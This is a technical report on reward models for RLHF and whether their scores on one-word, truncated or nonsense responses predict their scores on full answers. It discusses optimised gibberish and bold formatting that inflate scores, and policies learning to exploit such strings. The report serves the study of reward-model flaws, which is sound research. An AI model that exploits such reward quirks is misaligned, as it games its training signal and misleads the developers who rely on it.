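# Do Reward Model Judgments on Degenerate Responses Predict Judgments on Realistic Ones?

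## How a reward model scores a response, and which responses count as degenerate

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a numerical score meant to reflect how much people would like the response. Developers use reward models mainly to train chatbots. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to reproduce their choices, and developers then train a language model, called the policy, to write responses that the reward model scores highly. Developers also use reward models to pick the best of several responses from a trained model.

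Annotators normally compare complete answers, but a reward model "takes in any piece of text and returns a score", according to Interconnects' *Why reward models are key for alignment*. A single word, half a sentence, a blank or a run of random symbols therefore gets a number just as an essay does. Researchers have made use of this because short, odd inputs take little compute to score in bulk and might reveal what a reward model scores highly. Policies also sometimes produce such text when it happens to score well. Whether these scores help predict the same model's scores on ordinary answers depends first on where the scores come from.

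### From preference pairs to a score

The training data consists of triples: a prompt $x$, a response $y_w$ that an annotator chose, and a response $y_l$ that the annotator rejected. The annotator may be a person or a carefully prompted language model. To get from choices to numbers, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 statistical model of paired comparisons. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook, starts by giving every item a hidden strength $p$, so that item $i$ beats item $j$ with probability $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. Writing each strength as $e^{r}$ turns this into a function of the difference between two scores:

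$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Training adjusts the network to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible, which means minimising the average of this loss over all pairs:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

Suppose the chosen answer scores 3.0 and the rejected one 1.0. The difference is 2.0, and $\sigma(2.0)$ is about 0.88, so these scores imply an 88% probability that an annotator prefers the first answer. The loss on the pair is 0.13. If the annotator had chosen the other answer, the loss would be 2.13. Scores of 103.0 and 101.0 would give the same figures.

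Score differences also add up. If answer A leads B by 2.0 and B leads C by 1.0, then A leads C by 3.0, which implies a 95% preference for A over C. Real annotators' preferences may not add up this way, and *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves that scores can match a set of preferences exactly only if the log-odds sum to zero around every cycle of comparisons. For example, if most people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no scores can match those preferences. A uniform taste for concise answers or familiar formats creates no such conflict, so the scores can include it, mixed with whatever the annotators would have valued on reflection.

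Developers build a reward model from an existing language model. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, parts of words, punctuation marks and control symbols. At each token it computes a hidden state, a long list of numbers that summarises the text so far. Normally a final layer converts the hidden state into probabilities for the next token. Developers replace that layer with a linear head, which converts the hidden state into a single number by taking a weighted sum. The response's score is the number at the last token, usually the end-of-sequence (EOS) marker that closes the response. The standard recipe discards the outputs at all earlier tokens, in training and in use, and Nikulkov (2026) finds in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* that those outputs are mostly noise. The model therefore scores a blank response the same way as a four-hundred-word answer,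 by multiplying one hidden state by the same weights.

### What the loss leaves open

Take a reward model and add a constant $C(x)$ to all its scores, where the constant may differ from prompt to prompt but not between responses to the same prompt. For every training pair,

$$\big[r(x,y_w) + C(x)\big] - \big[r(x,y_l) + C(x)\big] = r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)$$

and the loss stays where it was. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, treat two reward functions that differ in this way as equivalent. The practical upshot is that scores are comparable only within a prompt. A 5.0 on one question and a 2.0 on another do not show that the first response is better. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, met the problem when they wanted the median score of several reward models, which is meaningless if every model has its own $C(x)$. Their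 fix was to add a small penalty that pulls the two scores in each pair towards a sum of zero. Most reward models have no such penalty.

The size of a gap is also less reliable than its direction. A typical pair has one label, which records only which response won, and a wider gap always lowers the loss on a pair the model already ranks correctly. *ResponseRank* (2025) points out that fitting such labels without regularisation could in principle push the gaps towards infinity. The smoothness of the network and limited training (commonly a single pass through the data) keep them finite. The 88% in the example above is therefore a rough figure.

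The loss leaves much more freedom in how the model scores responses outside the training data. Let $u(x,y)$ be any function that is zero on every training prompt and response and arbitrary elsewhere. Then $r + u$ has the same loss as $r$ on every training pair. If the blank string is not in the training data, $u$ could raise or lower its score by 100 points without changing the loss. *ResponseRank* makes the related point that a dataset that compares poems only with poems and code only with code provides no basis for comparing a poem with a program. The same is true of a blank string and a full answer, unless the data includes that comparison.

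This argument proves less than it might seem to, because every new answer is strictly outside the training set, and reward models handle plenty of new answers well. Nikulkov trained standard reward models of seven sizes and families on nine tenths of a public preference dataset, and on held-out pairs they scored the chosen response higher between 83.9% and 93.5% of the time. This generalization from seen answers to unseen ones must come from the network's architecture, what it learned in pretraining, and the details of the training run, rather than from the loss. Generalizing to held-out answers is easy because they come from the same sources as the training answers, which isn't true of a blank string.

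Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, worked out how the carrying-over happens. They ask how one training step on the pair $(y_w, y_l)$ changes the score of some unrelated response $\bar y$ to some other prompt $\bar x$. If the hidden states $h$ stay fixed and only the linear head learns, then

$$\Delta r(\bar x, \bar y) = \eta\, g \,\big\langle h_{\bar x,\bar y},\; h_{x,y_w} - h_{x,y_l} \big\rangle$$

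Here $\eta$ is the learning rate and $g = \sigma(r(x,y_l) - r(x,y_w))$ measures how wrong the model currently is. It is 0.12 if the chosen answer leads by 2.0 and 0.88 if it trails by 2.0. The angle brackets are an inner product, which is positive when two hidden states point in similar directions. Let $\bar y$ be a blank string. Its score rises when its hidden state is closer in direction to the chosen answer's than to the rejected one's. Every training step shifts the score in this way, whatever the pair is about, even though no annotator ever judged the blank string. Its final score is the initial score from the head plus the sum of thousands of these incidental changes.

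That could still be informative. If hidden states encode meaning, the word "kindness" may get its score from chosen answers that were kind, which is roughly what a researcher using one-word tests hopes for. But this depends on the hidden states, and changing how the reward is computed from them can completely change the result. Razin and colleagues compared ordinary reward models with implicit ones, which score a response by how much more probable training has made it. Both kinds used the same data, loss and starting language model. The prompts asked whether the model agreed with a statement, and the chosen responses expressed agreement. Both kinds ranked every original pair correctly. On paraphrases of the same responses, the ordinary models still ranked every pair correctly, while the implicit ones were right about 2% of the time.

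Less drastic changes to how a reward model is built also affect its scores. At each of three sizes, Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five small language models that differed only in their random seed. For each task, they made five reward models from each language model, giving 25 per task and size. On the two tasks that used preference pairs, summarising Reddit posts and continuing a dialogue as a helpful assistant, accuracy on held-out pairs varied across the 25 with a standard deviation of at most 0.8 percentage points. Yet on both tasks, when two reward models from different pretraining seeds each picked the best of 16 outputs, their picks differed more than half the time. Those were 2023 models with at most 3 billion parameters, but Eisenstein and colleagues saw no sign of the problem shrinking with size. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025), ten heads trained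 on one frozen language model and one dataset still gave scores that differed by more than constant offsets. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) found systematic differences between reward models built on Meta's Llama and on Google's Gemma, even with identical preference data and training settings.

### Judges and process reward models

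Everything so far concerns reward models with a scalar score. Two other designs also supply rewards.

A judge is a language model that reads the prompt, the response and some instructions, then writes a verdict such as YES or NO, or names the better of two answers. Some judges write no explanation, and developers use the probability of the token "Yes" as the reward. A process reward model scores each step of a worked solution, typically as correct, neutral or incorrect. It is trained on data in which annotators labelled each step. Lambert notes that these labels mark whether a step is correct, not whether the solution is making useful progress.

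The prompt-dependent constant arises only when a model learns from pairs. A model trained on labels for individual items has no such constant, as Eisenstein and colleagues observe, so a YES means the same thing on every prompt. A high scalar score for a blank string is harmless in itself because only the comparison with other responses to that prompt matters, whereas a YES for a blank string gives it the full reward whatever the other responses got. All three designs can still assign arbitrary values to responses unlike those in the training data.

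### What training does with the scores

A policy that simply maximised reward would end up in a strange place. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that its optimum is to produce the single highest-scoring string every time. If that string is nonsense, the policy writes nonsense. To prevent this, developers charge the policy for drifting away from the model it started as. The measure of drift is the KL divergence,

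$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)}$$

where $\pi$ is the policy and $\pi_{\text{base}}$ the starting model. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Zero means that the two models give every response the same probability, and the charge is steep when the policy favours text that the starting model would hardly ever write. According to Lambert, most RLHF implementations as of 2026 use a penalty of this sort.

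The policy's objective is then the expected reward minus $\frac{1}{\beta} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}})$, and the best possible policy has a closed form:

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\big(\beta\, r(x,y)\big)$$

This is because the objective can be rewritten as a constant minus $\frac{1}{\beta} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$, where $\pi^*$ is the right-hand side scaled to sum to one. The objective is largest when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$. Any constant $C(x)$ in the reward multiplies the right-hand side by the same factor for every response to a prompt, so the factor cancels in the scaling.

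The literature uses $\beta$ in two opposite ways. This report follows Christian, Thompson and colleagues, who multiply the reward by $\beta$, so a larger $\beta$ lets the policy move further from the reference model. Rafailov, Korbak and Lambert all write $\exp(r/\beta)$, where $\beta$ is the weight on the KL penalty, so a larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to the reference model.

Under the formula, whether a high score on a degenerate response matters depends on $\beta$ and on how likely the response was under the starting model. Suppose the starting model gives a nonsense string a probability of one in a trillion, and the reward model scores it 10 points above the ordinary answers. With $\beta = 1$, the optimal policy raises the string's odds by a factor of $e^{10}$, about 22,000, which leaves its probability at about two in a hundred million. With $\beta = 3$, the factor is $e^{30}$,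 about ten trillion, and the string becomes roughly ten times as likely as all the ordinary answers together, at a KL divergence of about 25 nats. But training uses only responses that the policy actually samples, and the policy might never sample the string. In practice, a common word with a two-point advantage could have far more influence.

### Kinds of degenerate response

A realistic response is the kind of complete answer a deployed language model would give to the prompt. A degenerate response is one unlike those the reward model was trained to compare. Researchers have studied five kinds of degenerate response, which overlap slightly.

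The simplest degenerate response is a single token. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) scored every token in a reward model's vocabulary as a complete answer to one prompt, a procedure now known as exhaustive token search. Their main prompt was "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" "Love" is a normal answer to that question, but the vocabularies are also full of code fragments and control symbols, which are not, so the test mixes realistic and degenerate responses. Even "Love" might be a rare input if most of the pairs in the training data were paragraphs long.

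An unfinished response is an answer cut off at some token. Such responses are common in real training because developers cap how much a policy can write. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) calls the reward of a response without an EOS token undefined, because the loss acts only on the final EOS token. It describes a workaround that gives these responses a flat −1. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* also warns that frequent truncation leads to unpredictable scores, and recommends replacing the score with a penalty.

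A contentless response is complete in form but contains no answer. It might be a blank string, a single punctuation mark, or a stock opening phrase with nothing after it. Such responses matter most with judges, for the reason given above.

The last two kinds are both nonsense text, but they are treated separately because reward models score them so differently. Random nonsense consists of tokens drawn without regard to the score, while optimised nonsense is found by searching for strings that score high. In the tests of *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026), random tokens scored far below good reference answers and optimised nonsense scored far above them. A reward model can therefore score gibberish low quite reliably in general and still give some of it very high scores.

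### Four meanings of "predict"

A claim that scores on degenerate responses predict scores on realistic ones can mean any of four things.

1. *The same ranking of responses.* Pair each degenerate response with a realistic counterpart, for instance the word "freedom" with an essay in praise of freedom, or half an answer with the whole. Score both lists and check whether the order agrees. The usual measure is the Spearman rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and around 0 for unrelated ones.

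2. *The same preference for an attribute.* Here only averages count. Christian, Thompson and colleagues found that reward models built on Llama rank words about individual achievement higher than Gemma-based ones do, while Gemma-based models favour words about relationships. The prediction would be that full answers with those themes show the same tilt.

3. *The same pairwise verdict.* Given two particular realistic responses, does the comparison of their degenerate counterparts pick the same winner? The measure is the share of pairs with matching verdicts. Guessing gets 50%.

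4. *A correct forecast of what a trained policy will do.* If a reward model gives its top score to some word or some string, will a policy that trains against it start to write that word or string, or text like it?

A reward model's preference for an attribute can carry over from single words to full answers even when its verdicts on individual pairs hardly do. For example, if answers about freedom score half a point higher on average than answers about love, just as the single words do, but scores within each theme have a standard deviation of three points, then a randomly drawn answer about freedom will score higher than one about love only about 55% of the time (assuming a normal distribution). That may be enough for learning which values a reward model leans towards, but not for replacing full answers with single words in an evaluation.

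Reward scores alone are not enough to forecast a policy, because the optimum also depends on $\pi_{\text{base}}$ and $\beta$, and an actual training run may stop well short of it. Christian, Kirk and colleagues note that it remains unclear how their one-word results interact with the pretrained model and the KL constraint. However, a forecast can succeed even for degenerate responses that have no realistic counterpart. A string of random tokens is not a short version of any essay, so a ranking of such strings can't be compared with a ranking of realistic responses, but a policy can still learn to write them.

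## Scoring every possible one-word answer

Researchers can realistically score every possible response only when responses are one token long. Llama models have a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens and Gemma models about 256,000, so there are tens of billions of possible two-token responses. Christian, Kirk and colleagues ran their exhaustive token search on ten open reward models. They put their question about the greatest thing ever into each model's chat format, scored every token as the reply, and sorted the tokens by score.

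Christian, Thompson and colleagues point out that a language model gives the probabilities of all possible next tokens in one pass, but a reward model needs a separate pass to score each token. Scoring every token with ten models takes about 1.8 million passes per prompt in total. Because this covers every token instead of a sample, it is certain to find each model's highest-scoring one-token response to that prompt.

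The ten models came from five developers and ranked between 3rd and 40th on RewardBench, a public leaderboard that tests how often a reward model prefers the better of two answers. Six started from versions of Llama 3 and four from Gemma 2, and the models ranged from 2 to 27 billion parameters. The highest-scoring token was some form of "love" for eight models, and "LIFE" and "freedom" for the other two.

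### Two models from one developer

Christian, Kirk and colleagues look most closely at two small reward models by the same developer, one built on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and the other on the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. The developer used the same preference data for both, according to the 2026 follow-up by Christian, Thompson and colleagues.

The Gemma-based model's top tokens are forms of "love", "felicity", "wonder", "hope", "bliss" and "joy". The list also includes "sonder", which the writer John Koenig coined in 2012 for the realisation that every passer-by has a life as complex as one's own. The token may instead be in the vocabulary because of German, where "sonder-" means "special". Either meaning would make a passable answer. The Llama-based model gives its highest score, 3.36, to "freedom" and also ranks "opportunity", "discovery" and "experience" highly. Christian, Kirk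 and colleagues describe this as a more individualistic and active picture of human value.

A vocabulary usually has several tokens for a common word, which differ in capitalization and in whether they start with a space. Capitalization affects the score considerably. In the Llama-based model, "LOVE" scores 3.25, "Love" 2.67 and "love" 2.28. If the gaps are read as preference probabilities, "freedom" is preferred to "LOVE" only 53% of the time, but to "love" 75% of the time. Freedom still scores higher than love when the capitals match ("Freedom" scores 3.27), but writing "love" in all capitals closes most of the gap.

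The two models differ even more in their lowest-scoring tokens. The Gemma-based model's are mostly words for murder and sexual violence, "Hitler", profanities, and slurs against racial and sexual minorities and disabled people. The Llama-based model's twenty lowest are nearly all fragments of code, with ".assertFalse" last at −11.43, but they also include "jihadists" and "homosexuals".

Christian, Kirk and colleagues see a strong influence of training for harmlessness in the first list and stronger traces of training for helpfulness in the second. This is hard to reconcile with the follow-up's statement that the preference data was the same. Part of the difference between the lists comes from the models' vocabularies. When the 2025 paper restricts both lists to tokens that Llama and Gemma share, code makes up only about a third of the Llama-based model's bottom twenty, and words such as "murderers",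 "shootings" and "slaves" appear. The Gemma-based model's list still has no code. The models do differ, but less than they appear to in the full lists, and differing training objectives are an unlikely cause.

### A long tail at the top

Raw scores can't be compared between the ten models because the average token scores −30.4 in one and 16.6 in another, and the variances range from less than 0.001 to 12. The shape of the distribution is more consistent. Its skewness is the average of $((r-\mu)/\sigma)^3$ over all tokens, where $r$ is a token's score, $\mu$ is the mean score and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. Skewness is zero for a symmetric distribution and positive for one with a long tail of high scores. On the tokens the vocabularies share, all ten models have positive skewness, though it ranges from 0.07, which is close to symmetric, to 1.76.

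In the small Llama-based model, "freedom" scores about 6.3 standard deviations above the average token, while the lowest-scoring token is less than 3 below it. Christian, Kirk and colleagues suggest that this asymmetry may suit RLHF, because training moves the policy towards high-scoring responses, where distinctions matter most. The asymmetry could also arise simply because very few tokens in the vocabulary answer the question, so any scorer that could recognise an answer would produce a long upper tail.

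The order of the lowest-scoring tokens rests on small differences. The small Gemma-based model's 22 lowest tokens all score between −9.25 and −9.625, and scores in that range move in steps of one sixteenth of a point, so many tokens tie and which one comes last means little. "Pathologist" is among the 22, six steps above the lowest score. Its place among the lowest few dozen of 256,000 tokens needs more explaining, and there is no obvious explanation in terms of values.

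### How far the ten models agree

To compare whole rankings, Christian, Kirk and colleagues use Kendall's $\tau$. Take every pair of items and check whether two rankings put them in the same order. If $C$ pairs are in the same order and $D$ pairs in opposite orders, out of $n$ items, then

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

Identical rankings give a $\tau$ of 1, unrelated rankings about 0, and reversed rankings −1. Without ties, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order is $(1+\tau)/2$, so a $\tau$ of 0.5 means they agree on three pairs in four.

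Every pair of models agreed more often than chance on the "greatest thing" prompt, but the amount of agreement varied widely. To explain the variation, the researchers tried to predict two models' agreement from whether they shared a base model, whether they shared a developer, how close they were in size, and how close they were on RewardBench. Each of the four predicted agreement on its own. When all four were in one regression, closeness on RewardBench had nearly all the predictive power, and sharing a base model had a marginal effect ($p < 0.10$). A stepwise regression kept those two predictors, with coefficients of 0.69 for RewardBench closeness and 0.05 for base model, and explained 80% of the variance in agreement.

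The 2025 paper concludes from this that reward models inherit biases from their base models, beyond what leaderboard position explains. The regression supports this only weakly. Christian, Thompson and colleagues cite a more impressive result from the same analysis, in which the choice of base model accounts for 27% of the variance in token rankings, presumably with leaderboard position left out.

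Ten models are too few to separate these influences. In Christian, Thompson and colleagues' ranking, the top three are all 27-billion-parameter Gemma models and the next three are all 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 models, so closeness in rank partly reflects a shared base model and size. Better evidence for inheritance comes from the follow-up, in which new reward models were trained on identical data.

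### The best thing and the worst thing

A single prompt can't show whether a word scores well because it answers the question or because the model scores it highly regardless of the prompt. To separate these explanations, Christian, Kirk and colleagues repeated the search with "What, in one word, is the best thing ever?" and the same question about the worst thing. The "best" scores closely matched the "greatest" scores, so the "worst" prompt provides the more useful comparison.

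Suppose, as a simplification, that a token $t$ has a general score $g(t)$ under any prompt, plus a part $v(t)$ that helps it as an answer to "best" and hurts it equally as an answer to "worst":

$$r(\text{best}, t) = g(t) + v(t), \qquad r(\text{worst}, t) = g(t) - v(t)$$

The difference between the two scores is then $2v(t)$ and their sum is $2g(t)$. The prompt-dependent constants that training leaves undetermined shift every token's score equally, so they don't affect the ranking by difference or by sum. The 2025 paper uses both rankings for the tokens that Llama and Gemma share.

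On the difference scale, all ten models' rankings look sensible, with words such as "happiness", "joy" and "love" at one end and "war", "cancer", "abuse" and "genocide" at the other. One Llama-based model has "pizza", "bacon" and "tacos" near the top. A model that scored words by their general pleasantness, whatever the question, could not produce this reversal, so the models do respond to the prompt even when the reply is a single token.

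On the sum scale, the top tokens are often noncommittal ones like "depends", "subjective", "debated" and "impossible", which are defensible answers to both questions, though one Llama-based model ranks "Belgium" fifth. The bottom tokens include code fragments, profanities, sexual terms and names for groups of people. The small Gemma-based model gives its lowest sum to "Jews", with "Africans", "Asians" and "Hispanics" close by, and the small Llama-based model ranks "homosexual" last. Several other models rank ordinary words last, such as "glanced", "Whereas" and a Persian word for "countries".

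Christian, Kirk and colleagues also measured how steeply scores change with a word's emotional tone, as rated from −5 to 5 in the AFINN-111 word list. On "greatest", scores changed more steeply among positive words than among negative ones in eight of the ten models, and on "best" in nine. On "worst", scores changed more steeply among negative words on average, but this was true of only five models.

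The researchers compare this with human framing effects. People attend more to the attractions when choosing between two holidays, and more to the drawbacks when deciding which one to cancel. They worry that asking annotators only for the better response may leave reward models less sensitive to bad ones. That could happen only if annotators were inconsistent between choosing the better response and choosing the worse, since otherwise both questions produce the same labels. A simpler reading of the slopes is that the plausible answers to a positive question are positive words, so those are the words the model has to distinguish between.

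### Common words score higher

A reward model should prefer good answers, whether or not they use common words. Christian, Kirk and colleagues tested whether models favor common words, using word frequencies from the British National Corpus, a large collection of written and spoken English. They regressed the scores on the logarithm of each word's frequency, then repeated the regression with a control for sentiment, because positive words are more common in English than negative ones. The table gives the number of models, out of ten, in which more frequent words scored significantly higher ($p < 0.05$).

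| Prompt | Frequency alone | Controlling for sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| "Best thing ever" | 10 | 2 |
| "Greatest thing ever" | 8 | 5 |
| "Worst thing ever" | 7 | 8 |

The paper likens this to the mere-exposure effect in psychology, the tendency of people to like things more after seeing them often, and suggests that word probabilities from pretraining may leak into the reward. The evidence is strongest for "worst", where an advantage for positive words can't explain the effect. For "best", the control removes most of the effect. Oddly, "best" and "greatest" produce almost the same scores, yet the effect is significant in two models for "best" and five for "greatest". Counting significant results can exaggerate small changes, so the sizes of the slopes matter more than the counts.

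If the leak is real, training would amplify it. Suppose the reward is a proper judgment $q(x,y)$ plus a leaked term $a \log \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)$, where $a$ is the strength of the leak. Substituting this into the formula for the optimal policy gives

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)^{\,1 + a\beta}\, \exp\big(\beta\, q(x,y)\big)$$

The KL penalty already pulls the policy towards responses that are likely under the starting model, and the leak counts that likelihood a second time. With $\beta = 1$ and $a = 0.5$, a word that was ten times as likely as an equally good alternative becomes about 32 times as likely. Christian, Kirk and colleagues suggest that this effect may contribute to chatbots' generic style. But corpus frequency only roughly approximates $\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)$, which depends on the prompt.

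The reward models do more than copy the probabilities of their base models. For the same question, the most likely next tokens in the Gemma base models include "The", "I" and "A", and in the largest one also "Pizza", "God" and "Chocolate". None of these is among the reward models' top tokens. Any bias the scores inherit from pretraining leaves plenty of room for preference training to reorder the words.

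### Comparison with human rankings

All of these comparisons are between different models or within the same model. To compare models with people, Christian, Kirk and colleagues used EloEverything, a website that shows visitors two items from Wikipedia, such as people or concepts, with pictures, and asks "Which do you rank higher?" The site converts the choices into ratings with the Elo system from chess. By January 2025 it had collected 1,805,124 comparisons from 12,515 users.

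The paper gives the number of items as 7,530 in most places and 7,350 in one. The correct number must be 7,530. Each comparison involves two items, so items appear 3,610,248 times in total, and dividing that by the paper's average of 479.4 comparisons per item gives about 7,530.

For this test, the researchers changed the prompt to "What one single thing, person, or concept is the greatest ever?" and scored the item names as responses. The names average 2.1 words, so many are longer than one token. "Unconditional love" came first in five models, "Sports bra" in another, and "Gödel, Escher, Bach" in another.

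The average $\tau$ between a model and the human ranking was 0.29, ranging from 0.22 to 0.39. A model and the site's users therefore agree on roughly 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. The average between models was 0.55, or agreement on a little over three quarters of pairs, so the models' rankings have a good deal in common that the human ranking doesn't share.

Some of that is probably due to the wording of the question. Users put "Universe" first and "Gravity" seventh, while the models' average ranks for both are around 320. Someone choosing which of two things to "rank higher" may well think of importance. "The greatest ever" invites praise, and the models give high scores to love, hope and happiness. The paper suggests that models trained only on text may also have blind spots about embodied life, and cites the low model ranks for concepts from nature and technology, such as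 "Breathing" and "Computer". This comparison can't separate the two explanations.

The human data has other weaknesses. The users are volunteers who are unlikely to represent any wider population and have no incentive to answer truthfully. Without records for individual users, nobody can check whether a few enthusiasts made most of the choices. The number of comparisons per item also varies widely, because users can add items at any time. "Evolution" had 3,195 comparisons, while the rapper Mac Miller had 6. Ratings based on so few choices are noisy, and noise in the human ranking lowers $\tau$ however good the reward model is.

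Agreement was weaker at the bottom of the human ranking. The value of $\tau$ was 0.19 among the 100 items that people ranked highest and 0.08 among the 100 lowest, where it corresponds to agreement on about 54% of pairs. Both figures should be lower than 0.29, since items within such a narrow band are hard to order. The gap between them fits the skewed scores, which separate good answers more finely than bad ones. Users ranked the Holocaust last of everything on the site, for example, but most of the models placed it substantially higher.

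### What a low score means

A high score in these tests is fairly easy to interpret. "Love" and "freedom" are reasonable answers, and they lose their advantage when the question is about the worst thing. A low score could have several causes, and because the scale has only one dimension, different kinds of bad answer end up together at the bottom. ".assertFalse" is malformed as an answer to anything. "Murderers" is a well-formed word and a terrible answer to "greatest", though a fair one to "worst". "Airlines" and "semesters", which are among the twenty lowest-scoring tokens for the highest-ranked of the ten models, are irrelevant.

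Low scores for names of groups of people are the most worrying case and the easiest to misread. A developer would want "Jews" to score low as the worst thing ever. But it also scores near the very bottom as the greatest thing ever, below most of the tens of thousands of other nouns that would be odd answers too. Christian, Kirk and colleagues suggest that annotators mostly see such words in unsafe responses, which they reject, so the words themselves pick up a low score. Hate-speech detectors have made a similar mistake with words like "Muslim" and "mosque". The explanation also fits how reward models are trained, since every rejected response lowers the score of any text with a similar hidden state.

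Users of the EloEverything site ranked "Black people" at about 202 of 7,530, while the average rank across the reward models was 6,591, so the low score isn't simply what any judge would give to an odd answer. When the researchers added up the base models' log-probabilities for the "best" and "worst" prompts, taboo words did not collect at the bottom as they do in the reward models. This suggests that the penalty comes from preference training, although the comparison covers only Gemma models and a word can be improbable for reasons unrelated to disapproval. The paper warns of "linguistic erasure" in chatbots trained with these reward models. The reward models may treat a mention of one of these groups differently in a full answer, because the rest of the answer can show whether the mention is hostile.

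Christian, Kirk and colleagues call the ecological validity of their findings uncertain, meaning that the results may not carry over to the conditions in which developers use reward models. Their prompt asks for a one-word reply, which gives the model almost no context for judging a word that is harmless in one sentence and offensive in another. Developers also publish too little about their training data for anyone to trace a particular low score to its source.

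In a follow-up, Christian, Thompson and colleagues expanded the three prompts to 54, half positive and half negative, and report consistent results, so the findings don't depend on one phrasing. But all 54 are variations on the same question about the best or worst thing. Few of the requests people make of a chatbot have a one-word answer, and the researchers acknowledge that short responses limit which prompts they can study.

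## Whether one-word preferences reappear in longer answers

Christian, Kirk and colleagues used a gradient-guided search to look for strings longer than one token that score very high or very low. They did this for one reward model, the small Gemma-based one that gives its highest score to "LOVE". Unlike exhaustive token search, this method is not guaranteed to find the highest- or lowest-scoring strings.

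For "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", the search found short strings that score about 9, twice the 4.56 of "LOVE" alone. The top two were "\*\* LIFE." at 9.45 and "\*\* LOVE \*\*" at 9.05. (Double asterisks mark bold type in Markdown, the plain-text code that chatbots use for formatting.) The researchers then dropped "in one word" from a similar question and searched for longer strings. One scored 9.68. It praises "authentic Love" and ends "Keep it imperfections beautiful Cheers friend!" Another, at 9.34, denies that any universal best thing exists and congratulates the reader.

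Much of this matches the one-word results. Love again scores near the top, as do noncommittal answers, which did well as single tokens on both the "best" and "worst" prompts. Strings of programming tokens score lowest, down to −16.97, and "Jews" appears in the lowest-scoring strings for both the greatest and the worst thing. "LIFE" is less expected, since no form of "life" is among this model's top twenty single tokens.

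No single token spelled "LOVE" scores above 4.56 on this prompt, so the asterisks add about 4.5 points, a gap that implies a 99% preference for the bold version. The model's top twenty single tokens all lie within about 0.7 points of one another, so formatting has a much larger effect than the choice between love, wonder and joy, at least in this reward model. Bold markers are also among the most likely first tokens when Google's Gemma 2 chat models answer this question, so a word in bold looks a bit like a real chatbot's reply. "Keep it imperfections beautiful" does not look like one, and Christian, Kirk and colleagues suspect that such broken grammar separates the reward model from any language model that developers would train with it.

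They also observe that the best short strings score lower for the "worst thing" prompt (4.56) than for the "greatest thing" prompt (9.45). That comparison means little, because adding a different constant to all the scores for each prompt would not change the training loss.

Christian, Thompson and colleagues describe the search results as "preliminary evidence" that single-token findings extend to longer sequences, and the original paper calls the search a proof of concept. Both descriptions are fair, because the search covered only one of the ten reward models and a few strings per prompt. It left out the Llama-based model that prefers "freedom", so it couldn't show whether the most interesting one-word difference also appears in longer text. The researchers also didn't formally test framing effects or agreement with human rankings on the longer strings.

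Even a much larger search of this kind would be a weak test of realistic answers. The search keeps whatever raises the score, whether or not it is grammatical or makes sense, so it ends up with extreme strings that a language model would hardly ever write. Two reward models could share the same highest-scoring strings and still disagree about most pairs of ordinary paragraphs. A developer needs to know whether a sensible paragraph about love outscores a sensible paragraph about freedom, but neither study scored such paragraphs.

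### Agency and communion

The 2026 study by Christian, Thompson and colleagues uses only one-word answers. Each of its 54 prompts combines one of three positive or three negative adjectives (such as "greatest"), one of three scope phrases (such as "of all time") and one of three ways of asking for a single word. The answers came from a psychological dictionary with two categories. Agency words concern individual goals ("success", "skills") and communion words concern relationships ("friends", "love"). The researchers scored these words with the ten reward models from the earlier study and compared the median rank of each category.

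On positive prompts, Llama-based models rank agency words higher and Gemma-based models rank communion words higher. The effect sizes are 0.40 to 0.43 in Cohen's $d$, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. If both groups follow a normal distribution, a value drawn at random from the higher group is larger than one from the lower group about 61% of the time.

The Llama-based models prefer agency only relative to the Gemma-based models, because both families have, on average, more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring tokens. The Llama-based models average 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words, while the Gemma-based models average 5 and 0.

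The split reverses on negative prompts. Llama-based models rank communion words higher than Gemma-based models do as answers to "the worst thing ever", and Gemma-based models rank agency words higher. The split therefore depends on the question, as the earlier rankings of best and worst things did. A second dictionary, which covers five moral categories, gives less convincing results on this point. Llama-based models rank authority words higher for both the best thing and the worst, and Gemma-based models rank loyalty and sanctity words higher for both. If those scores reflected what the models treat as good, the order should have flipped between the two questions, as it did for words about care.

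### From base model to reward model

To find out where the split comes from, Christian, Thompson and colleagues measured the probability that the underlying language models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, assign to each of 82 nouns from the agency and communion lists as the reply. On positive prompts, Llama ranks the agency words higher, while Gemma ranks the communion words higher. Both patterns reverse on negative prompts. This holds for both the chat and the pretrained-only versions of the two models.

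They also wanted to search the whole vocabulary for the tokens that most separate the two models. Suppose that one model, $\pi_1$, were the starting point of reward training and another, $\pi_2$, the result. Rearranging the formula for the optimal policy gives the reward that would have turned one into the other:

$$r_{1\to 2}(x,y) = c(x) + \frac{1}{\beta}\,\log\frac{\pi_2(y\mid x)}{\pi_1(y\mid x)}$$

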